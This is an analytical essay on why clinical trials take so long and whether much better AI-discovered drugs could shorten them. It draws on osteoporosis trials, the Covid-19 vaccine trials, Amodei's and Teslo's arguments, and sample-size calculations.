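The guideline uses six months because the available evidence suggested that most side effects first appear within a few months. Treating 100 people for a year is a check for side effects that take longer to appear. If none of the 100 has a serious side effect, the guideline says, the true risk over a year is probably no higher than 3%, which is the rule of three (3/100). A 3% risk is high for a drug that treats a mild condition. The guideline also acknowledges that testing before approval will not characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

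ICH E1 therefore sets a minimum of about a year, but this does not have to add a year to Phase III. Patients who started the drug in Phase II can count towards the 100 patients if they took the right dose for long enough. A company can usually apply for approval with six months of data. Regulators in the US and Japan want the twelve-month results before they approve the drug, while EU regulators will accept them afterwards.

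FDA asks for more safety data on some drugs, such as those whose animal studies or chemical relatives suggest a harm that develops late, and preventive drugs for healthy people, most of whom will never benefit. It also asks for more when the only evidence of benefit is a surrogate endpoint. This partly offsets the time that surrogates save, because a sponsor that proves the benefit with a small, quick trial may still have to treat more people to show that the drug is safe.

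Enrolling more patients can help a trial find a rare harm, but not one that appears only after the trial ends. A one-year trial will miss a harm that takes two years of treatment to appear, however many patients it has. To look for late harms, the denosumab researchers planned a two-year extension of their main trial and later lengthened it to seven years, so that women who had taken the drug from the start could be observed for ten years. Patients who got the drug in the meantime took it before anyone knew the effects of ten years of use. Regulators could require ten-year trials instead, but then everyone outside the trial would wait ten years for the benefit.

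### Why osteoporosis trials are so large

Teslo uses osteoporosis as the main evidence that good drugs do not guarantee quick trials. Teslo argues that the ovary-removal test in rats predicts human results so well that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet these trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, and only two candidates remain in late development. If trials are still slow in a field with such reliable drugs, better drugs from AI may not speed up trials elsewhere.

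The argument is mostly sound, but some of the numbers are less reliable than they look. Teslo gives no source for the 83.7%. The closest match is a benchmark from the data company GlobalData, reported by Pharmaceutical Technology, that 83% of Phase III drugs for postmenopausal osteoporosis go on to be submitted for approval. Pharmaceutical Technology also reports GlobalData's figure for osteoporosis as a whole, which is only 67%. The article with the higher figure is about a biosimilar, a near-copy of denosumab. Such copies are very likely to work, so if GlobalData counts them, 83% is too high for new drugs.

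Tests in rats don't always predict whether an osteoporosis drug will succeed. *Novel bioactive compounds in the treatment of osteoporosis* describes several drugs that looked convincing before they failed, and attributes the failures to drugs hitting the wrong proteins and to differences between species. One was Merck's odanacatib, which reduced fractures but was abandoned after a later analysis found that it raised the risk of stroke. A rat study may predict a drug's effect on bone density well without revealing a risk of stroke.

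The trial sizes come from a longer case study of osteoporosis that Teslo cites as her own, the Institute for Progress' *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*. Its two examples are odanacatib, whose programme enrolled more than 16,000 women and lasted 12 years, and romosozumab, which was approved in 2019 and needed two pivotal trials with a little over 11,000 people in total. The romosozumab trials must therefore have averaged well under 10,000 people. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* puts the typical osteoporosis trial at 5,000 to 10,000 women, also over three to five years. The range of 10,000 to 16,000 fits the biggest programmes better than the typical trial.

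We can check the lower range with the event formula. *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk* gives rates of fractures outside the spine for 15 osteoporosis trials. Among women without diabetes who took a placebo, 2 to 6 in every 100 had such a fracture each year. In the denosumab trial, the rate was 3.0 on placebo and 2.3 on the drug, about a quarter lower.

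A trial needs 508 events to detect a hazard ratio of 0.75. Osteoporosis trials often follow every woman for a fixed period instead of waiting for a set number of fractures, but the same formula determines their size. *BioPETsurv*, a paper about software for planning trials, shows how to calculate the number of patients needed by dividing the number of events by the share of patients likely to have one during the trial. A three-year trial needs about 6,600 women if 3% of those on placebo have a fracture each year, and about 9,800 if only 2% do.

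So a trial against placebo needs somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 women. Proving that a drug prevents hip fractures, the most dangerous kind, takes more women or more years because they are much rarer than other fractures. Trials can also need more women or more years when a new drug is compared with one that already works. Institute for Progress recounts that Mary Bouxsein, a bone researcher at Harvard, warned in 2008 that partly effective treatments were making it harder to prove that a new drug was better. If the existing drug holds the fracture rate at 2.3% a year and a new one prevents another tenth of those fractures, the hazard ratio is 0.9. Detecting that difference requires almost 3,800 fractures, and a trial with 16,000 women would take more than ten years to record them.

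The count of two late-stage drugs also depends on definitions. The case study names EB613, a pill from Entera Bio, and AGA2118, an antibody from Angitia, and it describes AGA2118 as still in Phase II. A market-research guide, *Osteoporosis Drugs in Development* (2022), listed 23 company drugs in Phase III. It may be counting copies and new versions of old drugs, while Teslo seems to mean new ones. Few new drugs are getting through, in any case. BIDMC's *Advancing a new regulatory pathway for conduct of osteoporosis clinical trials* says that no new osteoporosis treatment has won approval since 2019. (BIDMC is a Boston hospital whose researchers campaigned for smaller trials.)

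Shorter trials would remove only some of the obstacles to new osteoporosis drugs. A Phase III trial that counts fractures costs more than $500 million, and the head of the company developing EB613 told the Institute for Progress that a small company could not afford one. Merck spent an estimated $1.6 billion in today's money on odanacatib and never had a drug it could sell. The market also discourages development. Fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture get any drug treatment for it, cheap generics already exist, and romosozumab sold poorly because of its price, its injections and a warning about heart risks.

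All these figures are for trials that had to count fractures. In December 2025 the FDA accepted hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint, which should make future osteoporosis trials far smaller.

### Why enrolment is slow

Most people with a disease can't join a given trial of a drug for it. The denosumab trial took women aged 60 to 90 whose bone density at the spine or hip was more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for a healthy young adult, but no more than 4 below it at either site. Excluding women with the lowest bone density spared them the risk of three years on placebo, but it also removed the patients most likely to break a bone.

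Strict entry rules can sometimes shorten a trial. If a sponsor admits only patients at high risk, events come faster and the trial needs fewer people. But staff must screen more people to find each one who qualifies, as the cost formula in *BioPETsurv* shows. If they turn away the lower-risk half, they must screen two people for every one they enrol.

The trial in the table with a yearly event rate of 5% lasts 37 months. Suppose half of its patients have a yearly risk of 8% and the other half 2%. If the sponsor admits only the high-risk half and its sites screen no faster than before, enrolment drops to 250 a month and the trial takes 34 months, three fewer than before, but doctors learn nothing about how the drug works in lower-risk patients.

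Patients also need a site within reach, and someone whose doctor doesn't take part in trials may never hear about one. Sites also have limited staff. In a brief on AI in clinical trials, Bain & Company reports that more than half of sites face capacity constraints and say that trials have become more complex since 2020. Bain sells advice to drug companies and wrote the brief with OpenAI, so it has reasons to describe a problem that AI could solve. Some treatments can be tested at only a few hospitals. IQVIA reports that a third of the cancer trials that began in 2025 tested newer kinds of treatment, such as cell therapies and radioactive drugs, up from 11% in 2016. Many of these need specialised sites.

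Relaxing eligibility criteria might speed up enrolment, but IQVIA found that the median enrolment time rose in 2025 even though trials had slightly fewer criteria and somewhat fewer participants. The growing share of slow cancer trials may have hidden any benefit.

Companies also compete for the same patients, especially when one type of drug becomes fashionable. Muscara and Noll's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counted 184 company-sponsored obesity trials that finished or reached their main endpoint in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. Of the 184, 73% tested a drug of the same type as semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy. A patient who joins one of these trials usually can't join another at the same time.

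### What if AI multiplies the candidates?

Suppose the sites that treat some disease can enrol 500 patients a month between them, and AI supplies several promising drugs at once. A single trial would get all 500 patients each month and finish in 22 months. Five trials sharing them equally would get 100 a month each and take 49 months. Ten would get 50 a month each and take six years.

A disease would rarely have ten Phase III trials at once, because most drugs fail earlier. At the success rates Norstella reports, about 13% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach Phase III. Ten extra candidates would therefore add one or two Phase III trials, and most of the competition for patients would be among the smaller, earlier trials. But if AI also made the candidates better, more of them would reach Phase III. With success rates of 80% in Phase I and 50% in Phase II, four of the ten would get there,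 and each would need thousands of patients. Better drugs could therefore make trials wait longer for patients, unless the drugs were so much better that each trial needed far fewer events.

The supply of patients and sites can grow, though. The number of completed obesity trials more than tripled in three years, which could not have happened if capacity were fixed. Obesity is very common and the drugs are extremely profitable, so sponsors had the patients and the money to open new sites. The total across all diseases fell by 11% in 2025, to 4,364, according to Muscara and Noll, but they attribute the fall to causes such as regulatory changes, funding cuts and economic conditions, which does not suggest a shortage of places to test drugs.

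Trials for rare diseases can be limited by the number of patients. If 2,000 people in the world have a condition and half of them are willing and eligible to join a trial, ten drugs tested at the same time would have 100 patients each. A sponsor with more money could find these patients faster by opening a site near each of them, but there would still be only 1,000, so someone would have to decide which drugs to test first.

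## How did Covid-19 vaccines get through trials in under a year?

In 2020 the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech took a Covid-19 vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence to US authorisation in 11 months. Their pivotal trial enrolled more than 43,000 people and still produced its main result in under four months. Moderna, another American company, began human tests of a similar vaccine a few weeks before Pfizer and BioNTech and won authorisation a week after them.

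| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Chinese health officials release the genetic sequence of the virus |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| April | The first volunteers receive vaccines from BioNTech and Pfizer |
| 27 July | Both pivotal trials begin |
| 4 November | The Pfizer trial has 94 cases of Covid-19, and statisticians take a first look |
| 14 November | The count reaches 170, enough for the final analysis |
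| 20 November | Pfizer and BioNTech ask FDA for emergency authorisation |
| 11 December | FDA grants it |
| 23 August 2021 | FDA gives the vaccine full approval for people aged 16 and over |

US law lets FDA issue an emergency authorisation when it is reasonable to believe that a product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The product remains legally unapproved. FDA required stronger evidence for Covid-19 vaccines, according to the briefing document it prepared for its outside advisers (FDA, 2020). A Phase III trial had to show that the vaccine prevented at least half of cases, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%.

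The vaccine took about 16 months to go from the first human test to full approval, roughly half the time taken by osimertinib, the fastest drug that Brown and colleagues found.

### How the companies saved time

Much of the science was ready before the pandemic. Coronaviruses enter cells using a protein called the spike, and researchers working on MERS, a related disease, had found that two small changes hold the spike in the shape that best trains the immune system. Within 24 hours of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence, Moderna's collaborators had made the same two changes to it. The company began manufacturing for human trials within five days and, according to *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19*, delivered a vaccine 42 days after the sequence came out.

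Both vaccines consist of messenger RNA (mRNA) wrapped in tiny particles of fat. The mRNA molecule carries the instructions for making the spike. A manufacturer can switch to a new virus by changing those instructions, whereas setting up production of a protein vaccine typically takes over a year. Regulators had not licensed any mRNA drug or vaccine before the pandemic, as *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* points out, so they had no approved product to compare these with.

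Moderna designed its vaccine in about one of the 343 days between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the vaccine's authorisation, so a better design tool could have saved at most about a day.

The companies saved far more time by overlapping steps that usually follow one another. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a US Government Accountability Office audit of the federal vaccine programme, reports that some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies. Moderna started Phase II on 29 May 2020 and Phase III two months later, before Phase II had finished.

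Pfizer and BioNTech went further and put all three phases into one trial, which almost eliminated the usual wait between trials. In Phase I they compared two candidate vaccines at several doses. For each dose, 12 people got the vaccine and three got a placebo. Within weeks, the companies chose a vaccine and dose based on antibody levels and side effects. The first 360 people in the large part of the trial then served as Phase II, and the FDA also counted them towards the Phase III results.

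The companies also made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, which the industry calls manufacturing "at risk" because a failed trial would leave the maker with nothing to sell. The US government took on much of that risk. It signed production contracts for six candidates between July and November 2020, according to a later GAO report, and supported several vaccine technologies in case one failed. It also paid for Moderna's Phase II and III trials, according to *Super-rapid race for saving lives by developing COVID-19 vaccines*. Pfizer paid for its own trials, but it had a $1.95 billion government order for 100 million doses, conditional on authorisation. Early manufacturing shortened the wait after the trials rather than the trials themselves, and Americans began getting the vaccine three days after FDA authorised it.

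Enrolment was very fast. The Pfizer trial enrolled about 12,000 people a month at 152 sites, 130 of them in the United States. It was open to healthy adults and to people with stable chronic illnesses, so staff turned away few volunteers. Of the 44,820 people they screened, 43,548 joined. A trial that needs patients with a particular disease at a particular stage can't enrol people nearly as fast.

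The FDA made its decision three weeks after the formal request. Its staff had already read some of the manufacturing and laboratory data in a "rolling review" before the request arrived. During the three weeks, they checked the clinical data, ran their own analyses and held a public meeting of outside experts. Ahmed (2020) reported on Medical Xpress that Britain and Canada had both approved the vaccine before the American experts met.

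### What they still had to wait for

Volunteers in the Pfizer trial had two injections three weeks apart, and the main analysis counted only illness that began at least seven days after the second, so no illness counted in a volunteer's first four weeks. By 14 November, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with confirmed Covid-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group. The vaccine had cut the rate of illness by 95%. Moderna's trial, with 30,420 volunteers and doses four weeks apart, recorded 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, according to a literature digest from the University of Washington (2021).

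Cases came quickly because the virus was spreading widely and the trial included people likely to be exposed, such as health workers. Symptoms also start within days of infection, and a swab can confirm the cause. But each volunteer's risk was modest, with a rate in the placebo group equivalent to 7.3% a year, only about two and a half times the fracture rate on placebo in the denosumab trial. The trial reached 170 cases so soon because it followed about 35,000 people at once, for an average of 46 days each.

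If the infection rate had been a tenth as high, the trial would have had about 17 cases by mid-November instead of 170. Its plan called for a first analysis after 62 cases and a final one after 164. With the same number of volunteers and a steady infection rate, the first analysis would have come around mid-March 2021 and the final one around the end of that year. To finish on the original date, the companies would have needed more than 400,000 volunteers.

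The FDA also wanted a median of two months' follow-up after volunteers' second dose. Fink (2020) explained in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*, a presentation to the agency's advisers, that immune reactions to vaccines generally start within six weeks, so two months would give doctors time to see them. The follow-up would also show whether protection lasted beyond the body's first, short-lived response.

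About 37,600 people were in the main safety group. Half of them had reached two months of follow-up by 14 November, the cut-off date for the final case count. Since the waits for safety follow-up and for enough cases ended together, removing only one would have saved little time.

### Could authorisation have come sooner?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts the toll of delay at 10,000 deaths a day worldwide, and argues in *My vaccine crackpottery* that those deaths should weigh as much as harm from a vaccine. Amodei suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* that approval should arguably have taken about two months.

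The most developed proposal for going faster was a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed one in March 2020. Researchers would give young, healthy volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, wait for immunity to develop, and then expose them all to the virus. If half the unvaccinated people became infected and the vaccine prevented 95% of infections, a trial with 50 people in each group would produce, on average, about 25 infections in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group.

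Two doses, a week for protection to build and a few weeks of observation would take about seven weeks. A challenge trial that started on 27 July could have had an answer in mid-September, two months before the actual trial did. But researchers would first have had to produce a suitable strain of the virus and find a dose that infected people without making them dangerously ill. Britain's first Covid-19 challenge study, which did that work, began only in March 2021. It exposed 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29 to the virus. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill.

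Even a quick result from a challenge trial would not have brought authorisation forward much unless the FDA had also dropped its requirement for two months of safety follow-up. And a vaccine that protects people in their twenties may protect 80-year-olds less well. Supporters of challenge trials accepted that a larger safety study would have to run at the same time, so the disagreement was partly over how much of that study regulators should wait for.

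Authorising the vaccines straight after Phase I would have saved more time, but nobody could have known then that both would work so well. CureVac, another German company, also made an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19, and it was only 48% effective in its large trial in 2021. Some older experimental vaccines against other viruses had even made the disease worse in people who later caught it. The Pfizer trial therefore had a rule that would stop it if too many of the severe cases were in the vaccine group. Ten people developed severe Covid-19 after their first dose, and nine of them had received the placebo.

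Aaronson also raises the objection that moving faster might have reduced public trust. In polls at the time, 16% to 40% of Americans said they would refuse a vaccine even after full trials. The benefit of earlier authorisation also depended on supply. Pfizer expected to make at most 50 million doses in 2020, enough for 25 million people, so authorising the vaccine two months earlier would have prevented far fewer than two months' worth of deaths.

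Critics of faster approval often point to rare harms, the best known being myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Doctors in Israel and the United States noticed cases in early 2021, mostly in young men and teenage boys, within days of the second dose. The FDA added a warning that June, after Americans had received almost 300 million doses of the two mRNA vaccines. US monitoring later put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 for boys of 16 and 17 after a second dose of Pfizer's vaccine. The main safety data from Pfizer's trial included fewer than 150 vaccinated people of that age, so the chance of seeing a case among them was under 2%.

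Following the same trial participants for longer would have done little to reveal the myocarditis risk, because the harm appears within days of vaccination. This weakens the case for slower approval based on myocarditis. Six months of follow-up in the Pfizer trial, which contributed to the full approval, revealed no new safety problems. Detecting myocarditis took far more people, and doctors were always likely to discover it after authorisation, by monitoring ordinary use.

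Safety is a stronger argument against relying on very small trials. If 50 vaccinated volunteers in a challenge trial had no serious reactions, the rule of three would still allow a risk of up to 6%. With no serious reactions among the roughly 18,800 vaccinated people in the main safety group, the upper limit would be about 1 in 6,000. That difference matters for a vaccine that governments plan to give to hundreds of millions of healthy people.

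Early authorisation limited the evidence the trials could collect. Once the vaccine was available, keeping volunteers on placebo was hard to justify, and the companies began offering them the vaccine in December. That ended the chance of a long-term blinded comparison, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*. Data collected by March 2021 already showed protection fading, from 96% in the first two months after the second dose to 84% after four months.

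### Which savings could other drugs use?

Sponsors can combine phases outside a pandemic, but doing so is risky for most drugs. Most drugs fail in Phase II, so a sponsor that always started Phase III before seeing the Phase II results would waste most of its large trials. Combining phases makes more sense when a quick test can eliminate bad candidates, as antibody tests did for the vaccines, or when someone else is paying.

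Manufacturing at risk is more likely to pay off, because a sponsor can wait until Phase III is under way. About half of the drugs that enter Phase III eventually reach the market, so about half of the early production would be wasted. Sponsors can afford that if the drug is cheap to make. For most drugs, though, the decade before approval is much longer than the wait for supplies afterwards.

Regulators could use rolling review for any drug if they had enough staff, but the FDA could not give every application at once the exceptional priority it gave a few vaccines in 2020. The early research on coronaviruses is easier to repeat, since scientists can study other families of viruses and prepare vaccine designs before an outbreak.

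High case numbers also helped researchers test treatments, as in Britain's RECOVERY trial of hospital patients, but researchers can rarely find patients so quickly for other diseases. Sponsors of other trials could match the vaccine trials' size more easily than their infection rate. Suppose 43,500 women joined an osteoporosis trial, the drug reduced fractures by a quarter from the first day, and the fracture rate was otherwise the same as in the denosumab trial. The trial would reach the 508 fractures it needed in under six months.

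That would be at least four times as many women as such trials usually need, and the cost would rise accordingly. The trial would also run longer in practice, because bone drugs take months to work and regulators would still want a year of safety data. The first people to receive the Covid-19 vaccine needed only two injections, three weeks apart.

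## Would much better drugs make trials short?

The Covid-19 vaccine trials ended quickly partly because the vaccines worked so well. A trial needs far fewer cases to show that a vaccine works if the vaccine prevents 95% of cases than if it prevents 20%. Dario Amodei expects AI to produce many drugs that work this clearly, and argues that testing them will be quick. The mathematics supports part of his argument, but a highly effective drug shortens some stages much more than others, and in diseases that progress slowly it may hardly shorten the trial.

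### Amodei's argument

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner, directing laboratory work as a senior scientist would. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks cleverer scientists could have made many of these discoveries sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, it could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

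Medicines could not meet that schedule if trials took as long as they do now. According to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, drugs in the decade to 2020 took about 10.5 years to get from Phase I to approval: 2.3 years for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for regulatory review. At that pace, a drug that entered Phase I on the day Amodei's AI arrived would still be awaiting approval ten years later.

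Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so sponsors need huge trials to detect the benefit, and regulators struggle to judge whether it outweighs the harm. When a drug works very well, the trial can be smaller and the decision is easier. His example is the mRNA vaccines, which took nine months.

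He therefore thinks a new drug could take about a year from start to finish, with many drugs in trials at once and only "a few tries" at each problem. Three one-year tries would fit into five years, whereas three tries of 10.5 years each would take more than thirty. He still expects some waiting, and is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because scientists have to run some experiments one after another to learn what they can't deduce.

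Amodei returned to the subject in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). When Patel pointed out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, Amodei said trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel, not Amodei, then said "suppose it takes a year". Teslo attributes that line to Amodei, whose essay gives the same figure.

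Later in the interview, Amodei worried that AI would find drugs so quickly that "the pipeline will get jammed up". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) says that drugs with larger effects will bring smaller trials and quicker approval even under current rules, but that without reform the number of new candidates will overload regulators. So he doesn't claim that better drugs would be enough on their own.

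### Teslo's reply

Teslo objects that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites takes just as long when everyone is confident in the drug. Even a drug almost certain to work would have to show a benefit on some endpoint, and in chronic diseases the most important outcomes, such as disability and death, take years to appear. Sponsors can sometimes stop a trial early because the benefit is overwhelming, but Teslo doesn't see that as a general solution.

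The distinction is correct, but it leaves out the size of the drug's effect. A drug can be very likely to work and still help only a little. Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, where denosumab prevented only a minority of fractures outside the spine. Trials of such drugs are large partly because fractures are rare and the benefit is modest. If 3% of women on placebo have a fracture each year, a three-year trial of a drug that prevents a quarter of fractures needs about 6,600 women. If the drug prevented half, the trial would need only about 1,300. Amodei is mostly talking about the size of the effect and Teslo about the chance of success, so neither fully answers the other.

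Teslo's point about data is harder to answer. Most AI systems for drug development learn from experiments on cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. To predict reliably which drugs will work, they would need far more detailed human data, which only trials can supply. Biologists are still far from being able to predict results without experiments. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, they generally can't tell in advance whether a bacterium given a plant gene will make a working protein.

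A reader commenting on Teslo's article at Asimov Press objected that Teslo was thinking of today's specialised tools, while Amodei meant an AI at least as capable as the best researchers. The reader argued that such an AI would need no more data than those researchers do, and might invent faster ways to get it, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs made from a patient's own cells. Amodei also hopes for better animal and cell models.

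But people would still have to check those models against human results. Suppose an AI picked 30 drugs and all 30 succeeded in trials. By the rule of three, the true failure rate of its picks could still be as high as 10%. That is far below today's 90%, but too high to justify giving the thirty-first drug to millions of people without a trial.

### A drug that halves the risk

The imaginary trial from earlier enrolled 500 patients a month, and 10% of those on placebo had an event each year. The drug prevented a fifth of events (a hazard ratio of 0.8), so the trial needed 845 events and took 22 months. If the drug instead prevents half of events, the hazard ratio is 0.5 and the same formula gives:

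Events needed = 4 × 3.24² / (ln 0.5)² ≈ 88

The trial reaches 88 events in seven to eight months, with about 3,700 patients enrolled. It needs roughly a tenth as many events but still takes a third as long, because events come slowly at first, when few patients have joined.

If patients will take the drug for years for a condition that doesn't threaten their lives, the limit is now the safety guideline's standard of 100 people who have taken the drug for a year. With 250 patients a month starting the drug, the first 100 start within two weeks and complete their year about 12.5 months after the trial begins. An even stronger drug wouldn't shorten the trial. If the drug prevented 80% of events, the trial would need only 17 events, which would take less than four months, but the sponsor would still have to wait for the safety data.

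Data from Phase II patients could shorten that wait. The guideline's other requirement, six months of data on at least 300 people, would then be met at about the same time as the 88th event.

Some sponsors might prefer to save money by enrolling only 1,000 patients, in which case the trial would reach 88 events in about 15 months. But the sponsor would still need about 1,500 people in total who had taken the drug, and only 500 of them would come from this trial.

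A sponsor also has to plan the trial before it knows how good the drug is. If it planned for a hazard ratio of 0.8 and waited for 845 events, the better drug would lengthen the trial to about 25 months, because patients on the drug would have fewer events. Sponsors can avoid this by planning an early look at the results.

All of this concerns the pivotal trial, which takes up only part of the 10.5-year total. If Phase III took one year instead of 3.3 and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 8.2 years. Strong drugs would also have to get through the earlier trials and the review much faster to meet Amodei's figure of about a year.

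### How fast the strongest drugs have moved

Daraxonrasib, which the FDA approved in August 2026 for pancreatic cancer that has spread, is an example of a drug with a large effect. It blocks RAS, a protein that drives the growth of most pancreatic tumours. In a trial of 500 patients who had already had other treatment, median survival was 13.2 months on the drug and 6.7 months on chemotherapy. The hazard ratio for death was 0.40, according to epocrates' *Phase 3 trial shows unprecedented survival benefit in metastatic pancreatic cancer* (2026).

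Trial size depends on the proportional change in risk, so an extra six and a half months is a very large effect in a disease that kills half of patients within seven months, even if it may sound like the modest benefit Amodei complains about. By the event formula, a trial needs only 51 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 0.40.

The drug's maker, Revolution Medicines, announced the first human dose in June 2022 (Revolution Medicines, 2022) and the first Phase III patient in October 2024 (Revolution Medicines, 2024). It announced the main result on 13 April 2026 (CancerNetwork, 2026). The calendar below combines these dates with the approval date.

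| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First human dose to first Phase III patient | June 2022 to October 2024 | 28 months |
| First Phase III patient to main result | October 2024 to April 2026 | 18 months |
| Main result to approval | April to August 2026 | 4 months |
| **Total** | | **50 months** |

Almost everything about daraxonrasib favoured a quick approval. MIMS's *Daraxonrasib makes history in one of the deadliest cancers* reports that the difference in survival began to show after two months, and that median follow-up was only 8.5 months. The trial met its goals at the first planned analysis. The FDA accepted the application under a fast-review programme on 22 July, CancerNetwork reports, and approved the drug five weeks later. Approval still came more than four years after the first human dose, and over half of that time passed before Phase III began.

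Even osimertinib (984 days) and elexacaftor (1,043 days), the two fastest drugs that Brown and colleagues found, took almost three years. The FDA first approved osimertinib for lung tumours with a mutation that makes them resistant to older drugs of the same type. Its maker, AstraZeneca, already had one of those drugs, gefitinib, so the company was working on a familiar protein. A genetic test could identify patients with the mutation, and the FDA granted accelerated approval because tumours shrank, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer. Full approval came in March 2017, about four years after the first human test.

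Vertex tested elexacaftor in combination with two of its existing cystic fibrosis drugs, and doctors could measure the benefit within weeks using a breathing test. The company's first such drug, ivacaftor, also worked very well in patients with the right mutation, but its trials took roughly twice as long. So the strength of the drug can't fully explain why elexacaftor's trials were so short, and Vertex's experience with the earlier drugs probably helped too.

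Other fast drugs follow a similar pattern. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports clinical times of 36 months for the leukaemia drug imatinib and about 43 months for ceritinib, a lung cancer drug that was approved after Phase I. It attributes this speed partly to looking for a large benefit in a small group of patients whose tumours have a particular genetic change. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that the lung cancer drug adagrasib took 2.9 years from its first trial to its application for approval, compared with a median of 7.2 years for rare-disease drugs.

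These examples are exceptional, so groups of drugs are a better guide. *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* examined 13 drugs for patients with particular genetic or other biological markers. The drugs took a median of 4.6 years to get from the first human trials to the application for approval, and FDA review took a median of 5.3 months.

Brown and colleagues tested this more broadly. The FDA gives "breakthrough" status to drugs for serious diseases when early results suggest a substantial improvement on existing treatment. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found that these drugs took about 1.3 years less than others, with a confidence interval from almost no difference to 2.6 years. Developers of breakthrough drugs also get extra advice from the FDA, so the drugs' strength may not explain the whole difference.

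This record supports Amodei's claim that strong drugs move faster, but it does not yet support his figure of one year. Outside the pandemic, the fast cases took roughly three to five years. At four years per drug, ten years allows two full attempts in sequence.

### What fewer failures save

Better drugs can also bring treatments sooner by failing less often, even if no trial gets any shorter. Suppose a successful drug takes 10.5 years from Phase I to approval, as above. Using the same stage lengths and Norstella's success rates, a failed drug takes about four years on average, because most drugs fail in Phase I or II.

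If a company tests one drug at a time and each has a 10% chance of success, it will need ten attempts on average, nine failures and then a success:

9 × 4 + 10.5 = 46.5 years

If each drug has a 50% chance, the company will need two attempts on average:

1 × 4 + 10.5 = 14.5 years

Now suppose the company starts ten drugs at once, and they succeed or fail independently. If each drug has a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one works, in which case the wait is 10.5 years. Otherwise the company starts again with ten new drugs. If it takes about eight years for the last of the ten to fail, the average wait is about 15 years. If each drug has a 50% chance, the ten almost never all fail, so the average wait is about 10.5 years.

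| Chance that each drug succeeds | One drug at a time | Ten drugs at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.5 years | about 15 years |
| 50% | 14.5 years | 10.5 years |

The higher success rate saves 32 years when the company tests drugs in sequence, but only about four when it tests them in parallel. If the success rate stayed at 10% and every stage took half as long, the wait would fall to about 23 years in sequence, a smaller gain than from the higher success rate, and to about seven in parallel, a larger one.

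When many companies work on a disease, they already test many drugs in parallel, so the right-hand column is closer to reality. Higher success rates would still save a lot of money and greatly reduce the number of patients needed for trials. Two drugs with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance of at least one success, while ten drugs with a 10% chance each give about 65%.

Parallel testing helps less when all ten drugs act on the same wrong protein, because researchers may not learn of the mistake until patients have taken the drugs. The next ten then have to wait for those results, so the time needed for Amodei's "few tries" depends heavily on how long each round takes. An AI that chose the right protein would save a round of trials.

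### Ageing and prevention

Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case, because researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades to show that a drug extends life. The difficulty remains even for an extraordinarily good drug.

Suppose a drug halves the rate at which people age. An adult's yearly risk of death roughly doubles every eight years, so on this drug it would double every 16. This would be one of the greatest discoveries in medicine, but it wouldn't reverse the aging that had already happened. After a year, the body of someone who started at 70 would have aged six months instead of twelve, and their risk of death would be only about 4% lower than without the drug.

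The next table uses the event formula to estimate how many people a trial would need if their risk of death started at 2% a year, which is typical at about age 70.

| Length of trial | Overall hazard ratio | Deaths needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.98 | about 88,000 | 4.3 million |
| 4 years | 0.91 | about 5,100 | 59,000 |
| 10 years | 0.79 | about 730 | 3,000 |

This excellent drug works slowly, so for the first few years it would appear to have only a weak effect. If a different drug halved the same people's risk of death from the first dose, a trial would need only 88 deaths. With 500 people joining a month, it would reach that number in about 17 months.

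Preventive drugs face a similar problem. Amodei expects AI to find ways to prevent Alzheimer's disease, but says that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. McCarty notes that the disease develops over several decades. If people have to start a drug long before symptoms appear, its trial must enrol healthy people and wait for some of those on placebo to become ill.

Slow trials may also discourage companies from looking for these drugs. Teslo cites a 2015 estimate that bringing a new therapy to market a year sooner increases research investment by 7% to 23%. Even if AI produces good candidates for every disease, companies may put most of their money into diseases with quick trials, such as cancer.

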